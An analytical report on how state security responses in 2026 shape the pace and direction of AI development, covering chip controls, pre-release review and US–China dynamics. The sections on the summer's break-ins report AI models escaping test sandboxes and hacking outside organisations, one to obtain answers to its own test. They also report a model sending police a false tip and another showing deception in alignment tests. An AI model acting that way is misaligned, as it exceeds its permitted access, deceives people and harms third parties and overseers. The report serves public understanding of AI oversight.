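# How state security responses to advanced AI shape the pace and direction of AI development

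## What counts as a security response and what it can change

A state security response to artificial intelligence (AI) is a measure a government takes on AI in the name of national security, whether it restricts, directs or speeds development. Governments have limited chip exports, tested models before release, ordered models withdrawn and pressed companies into military work. Some analysts think governments may go further and run their own AI projects. The effects of these measures on AI progress are harder to state than their aims. A chip ban can slow a rival for a few years but also push it to build its own chips. A review meant to keep a new model away from hackers can also determine which companies use it first.

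### Why states care in December 2026

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 they became good at breaking into computers, and much of US AI policy has followed from that ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American test in July in which models had to cross a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, a task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. The strongest US models completed it six or seven times in ten, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, completed it once in ten. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the US figures show what those models can do rather than what ordinary customers get. Also in July, the US developer OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test environment it believed to be isolated and reached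 the live systems of another company, Hugging Face.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, said that AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, according to *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (PBS News, 2026). The companies have not broken encryption, but *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect the newer, quantum-resistant standards. The NSA both protects American secrets and reads foreign ones, so it has a stake in these discoveries no matter who makes them first.

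### Security measures, regulation and industrial policy

Whether a government measure counts as a security response depends on the reason the government gives for it. Consumer protection law deals with products that harm their buyers, and copyright law deals with who gets paid when a developer trains a model on books. Neither is a security response unless the government invokes national security.

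Political scientists use "securitization" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) separate talk of threats, which justifies secrecy and unconstrained action, from talk of risks, which justifies precautions and safety margins. In normal politics, people weigh AI's harms against other goods. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress that a successful securitization shows only that the portrayal persuaded people, not that the danger is real. A measure can therefore count as a security response even if officials overstated the danger or had mixed motives.

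A security response is often easiest to recognise by its procedure. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the EU's AI Office, which can demand access to a general-purpose model under a published statute, with the US government, which uses a classified threshold to decide which models to examine. When the US Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, no other agency reviewed the order. The responsible official told Congress that no such review was needed, according to S&P Global. But procedure can't be the whole test, because the executive order on model testing from the same month is also a security response, even though it is public and voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement.

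Security responses are harder to separate from industrial policy. Economists have no agreed definition of industrial policy, according to the Hinrich Foundation's summary of an OECD paper, *The return of industrial policies*. The term generally means government help that boosts or reshapes a particular economic activity, and the paper includes national security among the possible motives. A chip subsidy is therefore commercial industrial policy if it is meant to create jobs, and a security response if it is meant to keep production out of a rival's reach. This distinction is slightly artificial, and large programmes usually have both kinds of aim. According to *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2026), the Trump administration holds that the country's security and economic position both depend on AI, and that both need American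 technology companies to do well. Its efforts to speed up AI are therefore harder to classify than its restrictions.

### Pace and direction

Pace is how fast AI capabilities grow. Direction is what developers research, who leads and who may use the results. People often confuse the two, saying that a government "slowed AI" when it only changed who could buy a model.

The encryption case shows why the difference matters. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the leading US developers to pause their work on code-breaking mathematics, and that it's unclear whether all of them did. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA has pushed back on such reports. But DiMolfetta (2026) writes in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked firms to pause or narrow their cryptography research.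 If the request was real, the pause would mainly change the direction of AI development, because researchers who leave one problem can take up another, and overall capabilities might grow about as fast as before. Even so, code-breaking probably can't be fully separated from other research, since a model that improves at mathematics in general is likely to improve at attacking ciphers too.

It also matters whose pace a measure changes. In May 2026 IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of policy proposals from a US think tank, put China's AI roughly seven to eight months behind the US frontier. A measure could slow both countries and leave that gap unchanged, or slow China while the frontier advances at full speed. People who disagree about whether a policy "worked" often have different outcomes in mind.

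One forecasting study measures the pace of AI development against AIR-10, a hypothetical AI system that makes AI research ten times faster. Many forecasts of such milestones are conditional, meaning they apply only if a stated assumption holds. A common assumption is that there will be no deliberate slowdown, in which governments or developers choose to advance AI more slowly than they could. Forecasts that rely on this assumption exclude some of the strongest actions a state might take, and readers can easily mistake them for unconditional predictions.

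### What AI progress needs, and which tools reach it

AI progress depends on compute, skilled people, shared knowledge, money and permission to deploy. Governments can reduce or increase each of them.

| Input | Tools that restrict or redirect | Tools that add |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Support for building data centres |
| Skilled people | Deemed-export rules, security clearances | Government hiring programmes |
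| Shared knowledge | Secrecy rules, requests to pause a line of research | Shared lists of software flaws and their fixes |
| Money | Exclusion from government supply chains | Military contracts, grants, purchases of shares |
| Permission to deploy | Pre-release review, licences for foreign users | Early access for chosen partners, lawsuits against state AI laws |

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the compute used by frontier systems, and that the cost of working at the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. Compute is the easiest input for an outside government to withhold because chips are physical goods made by a small number of companies. Governments usually withhold it through export controls, which require a government licence before a listed item or technology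 goes to foreign countries or persons. The US Commerce Department can also notify a single company, through an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for specified exports. According to the law and policy site Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly over chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China.

The United States has relied on skilled people moving there. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers who move to the country has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. Security rules affect these people largely through "deemed exports", in which the law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review explains that the rules count anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident as a foreign national. So a company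 that employs engineers from abroad can break export law without anything leaving its office.

Shared knowledge includes published papers, open software and what engineers remember when they change jobs. It also includes model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some developers publish their weights, and no government can recall those copies. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the United States tried to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source code, and the government had removed most of the restrictions by 2000. Secrecy is more likely to work when only a few companies hold the knowledge, as they do with much of the knowledge behind today's most advanced AI.

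Money comes mainly from investors. US private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe the leading developers as commercially fragile, because their borrowing runs far ahead of their earnings. A government that takes such a firm's best product off the market could therefore hurt its ability to pay for the next one, and a measure aimed at users would turn into a measure that affects pace. (How long a ban would have to last for that is an open question.)

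A government that pays can also ask for things in return. Contracts, shareholdings and conditions can add up to soft nationalization, a gradual increase in government control over AI companies without a change of ownership. In a government-led project the state decides when development starts and stops and acquires the finished model. There is a route to much the same place through compute. If a state project monopolised the necessary chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, and the government would not have to nationalize a single company, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

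In 2026, Washington was most active in the area of permission to deploy. Pre-release review is government testing of a model before the developer offers it to the public. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. During that time, a developer can still train its next model and use the finished one in its own research. The delay first affects customers, who wait longer for the model, and competitors, who have longer before they face a rival product.

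Other states also respond to these effects. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal for years and later kept the ability to deny access to it, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Such reactions eventually undo the original advantage. Reactions can also magnify a measure's effects. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the more catastrophic Americans believe the effects of frontier AI to be, the stronger the case for controls on China, and the more reason China has to see US developers as part of a national security project. Beijing could then tie its own developers more closely to the state, which would give each government more evidence for its fears.

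### The main actors

The leading US developers are Anthropic (which makes the Claude, Mythos and Fable models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Their best-known Chinese counterparts are Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which have all published the weights of prominent models. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough at cyber operations to fall under the new review. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models, and RUSI notes that both have shifted their language from "safety" towards "security". In China, the National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy and steers large investments, the Cyberspace Administration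 oversees public AI services, and the Ministry of State Security handles counter-intelligence.

### Chronology, October 2022 to December 2026

The main sources for the entries up to June 2026 are Woodward and Rogoyski and accounts by two law firms: McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* and HSF Kramer's survey of the new rules (2026).

- October 2022: the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
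- October 2023: the Commerce Department publishes a second round of chip rules.
- October 2023: President Biden orders developers of large models to share safety test results with the government.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration extends export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes his predecessor's AI policies.
- May 2025: the Trump administration rescinds the rule on weights before its main obligations take effect.
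- July 2025: the White House publishes an action plan to cut AI regulation and build infrastructure.
- November 2025: Anthropic discloses that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations.
- Early 2026: the US government designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tries to limit how the military uses its models.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs the order that sets up voluntary pre-release review.
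- June 2026: a presidential memo tells security agencies to adopt AI faster and to guard frontier models, reports DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*.
- 12 June 2026: the Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a restriction it lifts on 30 June.
- Late June 2026: the administration reportedly asks OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model.
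- August 2026: the NSA seeks access to every AI model, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.
- 4 October 2026: President Trump puts his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force, days after AI executives signed a voluntary accord, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).
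- 2 December 2026: the NSA announces that AI companies have found weaknesses in some current encryption.
- 6 December 2026: VandeHei reports the request to pause code-breaking research, which the NSA disputes two days later.

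## When concern about AI leads to security measures

Four things usually have to happen before worry about AI becomes a state security response. Somebody notices a warning sign, such as a model that can break into a bank's computers. Officials describe the sign as a national security matter rather than a product fault. A person with authority decides to act. An agency then finds a statute, order or contract that lets it make a company do something. Each of these steps failed at least once in 2026.

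The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out of a test for a second time until July, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it. Efforts to frame such incidents as a security threat failed, at least at first, when Meta and Anthropic traced similar break-ins to a contractor's configuration error, which made the problem look like one for engineers. In May, President Trump refused to sign an order that his own officials had spent weeks negotiating. In October, his new AI task force told companies they must report incidents but named no penalty for failing to do so.

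### How an issue becomes a security issue

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives the standard account of the framing step. It treats security as something people do with words rather than as a property of the danger itself. In a "securitizing move", a speaker, usually an official, declares that something valuable (the "referent object") faces a threat to its existence and asks for measures outside the normal rules. The move succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. Until then, the issue is either outside politics altogether or part of ordinary policy, where people argue over budgets and trade-offs.

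A move is more likely to succeed if its story contains a point of no return and a way out, if the speaker holds a position of authority, and if the threat resembles things people already fear. Hacking meets the last condition because people have heard of stolen passwords and frozen hospital computers. At least until this summer, an AI system escaping human control resembled little outside fiction.

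For Buzan and his co-authors, a securitization has succeeded once the audience's acceptance would let officials justify emergency measures, whether or not the government then takes any. The theory is therefore better at explaining who is listened to than at predicting what follows. It is also vague about whose acceptance counts, as critics often complain, and the spring of 2026 illustrates the problem. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites a May poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In that poll, 79 per cent wanted the government to test models before release and 87 per cent wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones. More than 60 of the president's prominent supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking for mandatory testing. But the president was the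 audience whose acceptance mattered that week, and he wasn't persuaded.

Didier Bigo and other critics add that security agencies extend their reach more through routine work than through dramatic speeches. There is some evidence for that here too. The day after the president declined to sign, Görgen (2026) wrote in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly already forming an interagency task force to run classified evaluations.

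### Three concerns that call for different measures

People who call AI a security problem can mean that a rival country will get ahead, that outsiders will misuse AI for hacking or weapons, or that humans will lose control of AI systems. These fears call for different measures.

| Concern | Measures that restrict | Measures that add |
|---|---|---|
| A rival gets ahead | Export controls, protection of model weights against theft | Fewer rules at home, support for data centres, faster military adoption |
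| Outsiders misuse AI | Pre-release review, limits on who may use a model | Early access for defenders, money for finding and fixing software flaws |
| Humans lose control of AI | Incident reporting, independent audits, powers to halt a model, a deliberate slowdown | Research on monitoring and controlling AI |

One measure can serve several of these aims. A senior White House official told TechCentral.ie that "AI hawks" such as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth worry that people will abuse the technology and want to keep it from reaching China. Limiting a hacking model to a short list of customers addresses both concerns.

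Concerns about AI also conflict, because people who fear a rival country often conclude that their own should have fewer rules. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement in which President Trump calls global technological dominance a "national security imperative". Companies make the same argument. In its submission for that plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

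Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month gained by moving faster helps national security more than oversight could by removing risks. He argues that it rests on three false assumptions. The first is that technological leads last. Abiri answers that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow developers down. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. The third is that the faster country is the safer one. Abiri thinks that racing instead puts the tools for information warfare and biological weapons into more hands and ends with countries deploying systems they can't control. If Washington and Beijing both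 reason this way, each drops safeguards because of the other, and both become more vulnerable.

Leads look more durable than they did in 2025, given the estimate that China was still seven to eight months behind in May 2026. A lead of that length is useful if defenders repair their software before attackers get the same abilities. The evidence on whether regulation slows innovation is thin. Abiri notes that much of the research concerns environmental rules, which are a poor guide to the effects of holding back a new model for weeks in a market where leads last months. His argument about safety seems the strongest to me. It applies to both racing and cautious states, because being first does not protect a country's hospitals once the second-placed developer has a model that can attack them.

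### Why serious concern might force the state to act, and why it might not

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that governments will intervene in AI development. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US would have some form of government project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would decide the military balance, and that no state would leave it to a start-up that can't keep foreign spies out. He expected governments to change course suddenly, as they did in early 2020, when they went from ignoring COVID-19 to closing their economies within weeks.

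The United States has treated military and technological superiority as a priority for decades, and private companies now build the technology on which that superiority may depend. In a more gradual version of the argument, officials will therefore add controls one at a time as their concern grows, and will take over companies only as a last resort. On this view, a sufficiently frightened government would find ways around today's legal and economic obstacles.

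The obstacles are substantial, though. The first Trump-era instinct is to leave markets alone: one source told Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that the president "just hates regulation". Companies also lobby. Görgen reports that Anthropic's spending on it rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later. (Anthropic favoured the testing order, so more lobbying doesn't always mean more resistance.)

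The government is also short of money and expertise. The June order came with no new budget. The text published by the White House required budget officials to find out whether existing grant programmes had money to spare for AI tools that detect software flaws. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration has gutted the agencies it would need for oversight. Kahn adds that experts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation may not have access to classified information that would help them judge a model's risks.

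Another obstacle is that officials may not be able to see some of the most important milestones. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from the shaking it causes in the ground. If a company reached AIR-10, with AI making its research ten times faster, the first signs would be shorter projects and busier computers inside the company. Officials would depend on the company to tell them, and the company might not be sure itself. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the pandemic is weakest here, because people could see hospitals filling up.

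### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 made concern about AI concrete for officials. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS, Anthropic said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The company limited access to selected partners, mostly technology firms and banks, so that they could repair their software first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). In Buzan and his co-authors' terms, Bessent was the speaker and the financial system was the referent object.

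The decision took much longer. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent privately complained that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly, and that the two disagreed over who was responsible for what. The Commerce Department wanted to keep control of model testing, while the intelligence agencies wanted it for themselves. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, publicly suggested that the government might license models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then wrote that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

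The resulting draft let developers choose to give the government access up to 90 days before release, and it ruled out mandatory licensing. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. David Sacks, who had left his post as the president's AI adviser in March, had reportedly indicated that week that he wouldn't oppose the plan, but he then phoned Trump to warn that voluntary review could become licensing and slow American companies down. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, also spoke to the president. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

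Fear of a rival therefore outweighed fear of misuse for only twelve days. On 2 June Trump privately signed a version that cut the 90 days to 30. The lobbying firm BGR found one other notable change, a role for the commerce secretary. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to the vice-president, says in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". CSIS argues that the order shows Mythos changed very little, since most leading developers already had testing agreements with the government. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order as a real turn towards caution.

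These readings differ mainly in what they compare the order with. Cooksey compares it with the May draft, CSIS with the licensing scheme that Hassett had floated, and Klare with the hands-off policy of 2025. Klare's comparison is probably the most useful for judging whether concern leads to action. By that standard, Mythos did lead the government to act, though only by adopting a measure that companies could decline.

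The White House had also been acting without any order. Kahn reports that it had blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, while paying less attention to OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5, a model of almost equal ability. On 26 May, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that without a settled process, the next serious threat would bring a rushed and probably excessive response. Less than three weeks later, the Commerce Department cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models. That fits their warning, although the president had by then signed the order they wanted. Agencies were still designing the review, and officials who felt they had an emergency didn't wait for it.

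### The summer's break-ins

Mythos raised fears of misuse, but the break-ins that companies disclosed from July onwards were closer to loss of control, because nobody had told the models to attack real targets. OpenAI's system attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to questions about its own hacking skills, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. A Meta model told to attack a fictitious company attacked a real one with the same name.

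The incidents had different causes. Anthropic's and Meta's models reached the internet because a contractor had left access open. OpenAI's model found and used an unknown flaw to get out, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). OpenAI's case is therefore the best evidence of a control problem, although even there the model was pursuing the goal of its test. Johannes Klingebiel of Media Lab Bayern, a German media innovation centre, told Straight Arrow News in *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* that talk of a model "going rogue" shifts blame from the company to the machine. Framing an incident as a security matter can suit a developer that would otherwise face questions about negligence.

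Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, lawmakers proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let federal authorities halt models, and a bipartisan group of six proposed independent security audits for the most powerful ones, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). In August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings. According to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026), the administration met the companies and worked with them on safety measures that it kept secret, an approach lawmakers called "ad-hoc".

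President Trump's own framing of AI barely changed. In September the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told senators that Congress had about a year to act. Less than a week later, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", promised to promote the technology, and opposed any international authority over it (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*). On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a term he had said made the technology sound fake. He adopted the vocabulary of people who fear losing control of AI but concluded that America must build it first. The order may still have practical effects, because it gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*), and later rules could apply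 to whatever that definition covers.

Ten days after the renaming, the administration's tone changed. Anthropic told the government that a model had submitted twenty visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. The president's new Super Intelligence Force replied that reporting and repairing such incidents was "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation" for every AI company, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

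The harm was small compared with July's. The State Department processed none of the applications, and nobody had hacked its systems. Officials may have reacted more strongly because this time the model had misused the government's own services, or because incidents had been accumulating for months. The statement didn't say what would happen to a company that kept quiet. The force cited a memorandum of understanding that the companies had signed, which suggests the administration was relying on their wish to stay on good terms with it.

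### China's official framing

Chinese officials have mentioned the risk of losing control of AI more explicitly than the US president has. In September 2025, a national cybersecurity standards committee published version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which lists loss of human control over AI among the risks to guard against. The framework is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

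President Xi Jinping had told a study session of the Communist Party's Politburo that April that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as unprecedented opportunities. He called for faster work on AI laws and for early-warning and emergency-response systems. He also urged self-reliance in AI, including in high-end chips. In China too, then, worry about the technology accompanies the wish to catch up with a rival, and a call for faster legislation doesn't show how much the resulting rules would restrict Chinese developers.

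The Chinese government also has reason to doubt that US policy has changed. A June analysis from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, concluded that the US directives issued that month had not abandoned the policy of putting innovation first and regulating lightly. This is an academic view, not the government's, but a Chinese official who shares it would see little US restraint to match.

### Which concern has moved governments most

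Fear of misuse, especially hacking, led to most of the new US limits on AI developers in 2026, including the June order and the limits on who could use Mythos. Officials also cited cybersecurity when they forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable model in June, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British government testers until US systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Hacking lends itself to government action because a company can demonstrate it, a cabinet secretary is already responsible for the banks it threatens, and letting defenders use a new model first delays the developer by weeks rather than years.

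Fear of a rival has shaped policy for longer, driving chip controls since 2022. It also limits what officials will do about the other two concerns, as the cancelled signing in May showed. Measured by years and money, it would rank as the most influential. The concerns overlap, since the officials who want to keep hackers away from a model often have Chinese hackers in mind. A rough way to separate them is to ask whether a measure would exist if China had no AI industry. The June order probably would, because criminals can attack banks too, but the chip controls would not.

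Of the concerns about AI, governments have acted least on loss of control, despite the summer's evidence. That concern has led to bills, letters, a reporting demand with no stated penalty and, in China, official guidance that isn't binding on companies. American officials responded to the break-ins mostly as cyber incidents, and the tools they already had also prioritize cybersecurity. The threshold for review under the June order depends only on a model's cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its supervisors could stay below that threshold, and the government would have no set point at which to examine it.

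## Government testing before release

US pre-release review is based on one section of the executive order that the White House issued on 2 June 2026. Participating developers go through four steps.

1. Government testers measure how well the model can hack, using classified benchmarks. The simulated corporate network that British and American testers used in July gives some idea of what such a test might involve.
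2. The NSA's director decides whether the model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The director consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian networks. Developers can ask for a decision while they are still building the model.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its trade secrets.
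4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, mainly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does. The public could therefore wait much longer than 30 days. The reduction from the earlier draft's 90 days is also smaller than it looks, because the draft described in Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) counted those days back from public release, with no separate partner stage to lengthen the wait.

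The same section rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The order ends with a clause, standard in executive orders, that prevents anyone from enforcing it against the government in court, so a developer whose review overran would have no claim under it.

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that, because the threshold is secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross it and cannot comment on it as they usually would on a federal standard. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes using research centres that already work for the Defense Department as outside assessors, and concedes that this would take extra time. There is a decent argument for keeping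 the benchmarks secret, though, because attackers could use published tests to improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners, which the Federation also wants, would carry much less of that risk.

### The unpublished August framework

Officials had 60 days to turn these steps into a detailed framework. They met the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 4 August officials briefed a larger group of companies but did not publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, so the administration could have released it.

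Most of what outsiders know comes from people who heard about the briefings. According to their account in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is closed-source (the developer keeps the weights to itself), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. National security risks could include more than hacking, but the order's only benchmark is a cyber one. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, adds that officials want models as close to launch-ready as possible, and that a mix of administration officials, rather than a single agency, will run the review.

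Open models fall outside the framework. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. The review therefore covers the strongest models, from companies that mostly cooperate already, and misses the foreign ones that worry Washington. It's unclear whether the exclusion helps American developers of open models. They avoid the wait, but Nolan reports fears that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

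The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked, among other things, whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators had asked officials a week earlier about the industry's influence on the framework. The demands the president's task force made that month concerned incident reporting, not the review of new models.

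### Who delayed which release

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a delay at the government's request, because the company said what it would have done otherwise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it had planned an open launch for 26 June but was starting with a limited preview because the government had asked it to, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The request came from the White House's cyber and science offices, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days before the launch, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

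About twenty companies got the preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. The two accounts describe different degrees of government power, because a company that only reports its choice of customers still controls that choice. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the model went on general release on 9 July. The request therefore delayed most customers' access by thirteen days.

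Governments can get early access to a model without delaying its release. OpenAI had shown the White House what GPT-5.6 could do before anyone asked it to limit the launch, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

Developers also hold models back for their own reasons. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The reported problems do not involve the order's cyber threshold, so counting GPT-6.1 Astra as a delay caused by government would exaggerate the effect of security policy.

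Anthropic first chose to restrict Mythos Preview to selected partners, but the White House caused some of the later delay when it stopped the company from adding more.

### Whether the review amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, makes the fullest case that government testing before release amounts to licensing. In a licensing system, the government sets the standard, decides who gets early access and decides when the public may have the product. The think tank argues that the administration was doing all three by August. Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. OpenAI then agreed to hold back GPT-5.6, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. In the think tank's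 view, no single step created a licence, but every other developer could see from Anthropic's treatment what might happen if it refused.

Critics on the right agree. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement an involuntary preapproval regime. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that it would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under President Biden.

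Just Security gives more weight to the word "voluntary", arguing that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a permit system. It says the order invokes no statute that would support one, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to run one. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden also read the order as light-touch. They find no penalties for companies that stay out, but warn that those companies may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or trusted-partner status. The link between the two June cases may be weaker than the critics suggest, because Axios' source said OpenAI was already working with officials on the GPT-5.6 release before Anthropic lost its models.

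Just Security's argument is convincing about the law but less so about practice. A court can stop an unlawful permit system only if somebody sues. OpenAI had little reason to sue over thirteen days, since a lawsuit would probably have lasted longer and would have antagonised a government that buys its products. In June and July, the government's requests therefore worked much like a licence for closed models about as capable as Mythos. Such an informal system can even be worse for a developer than a formal one, which would normally come with a deadline, written reasons and an appeal.

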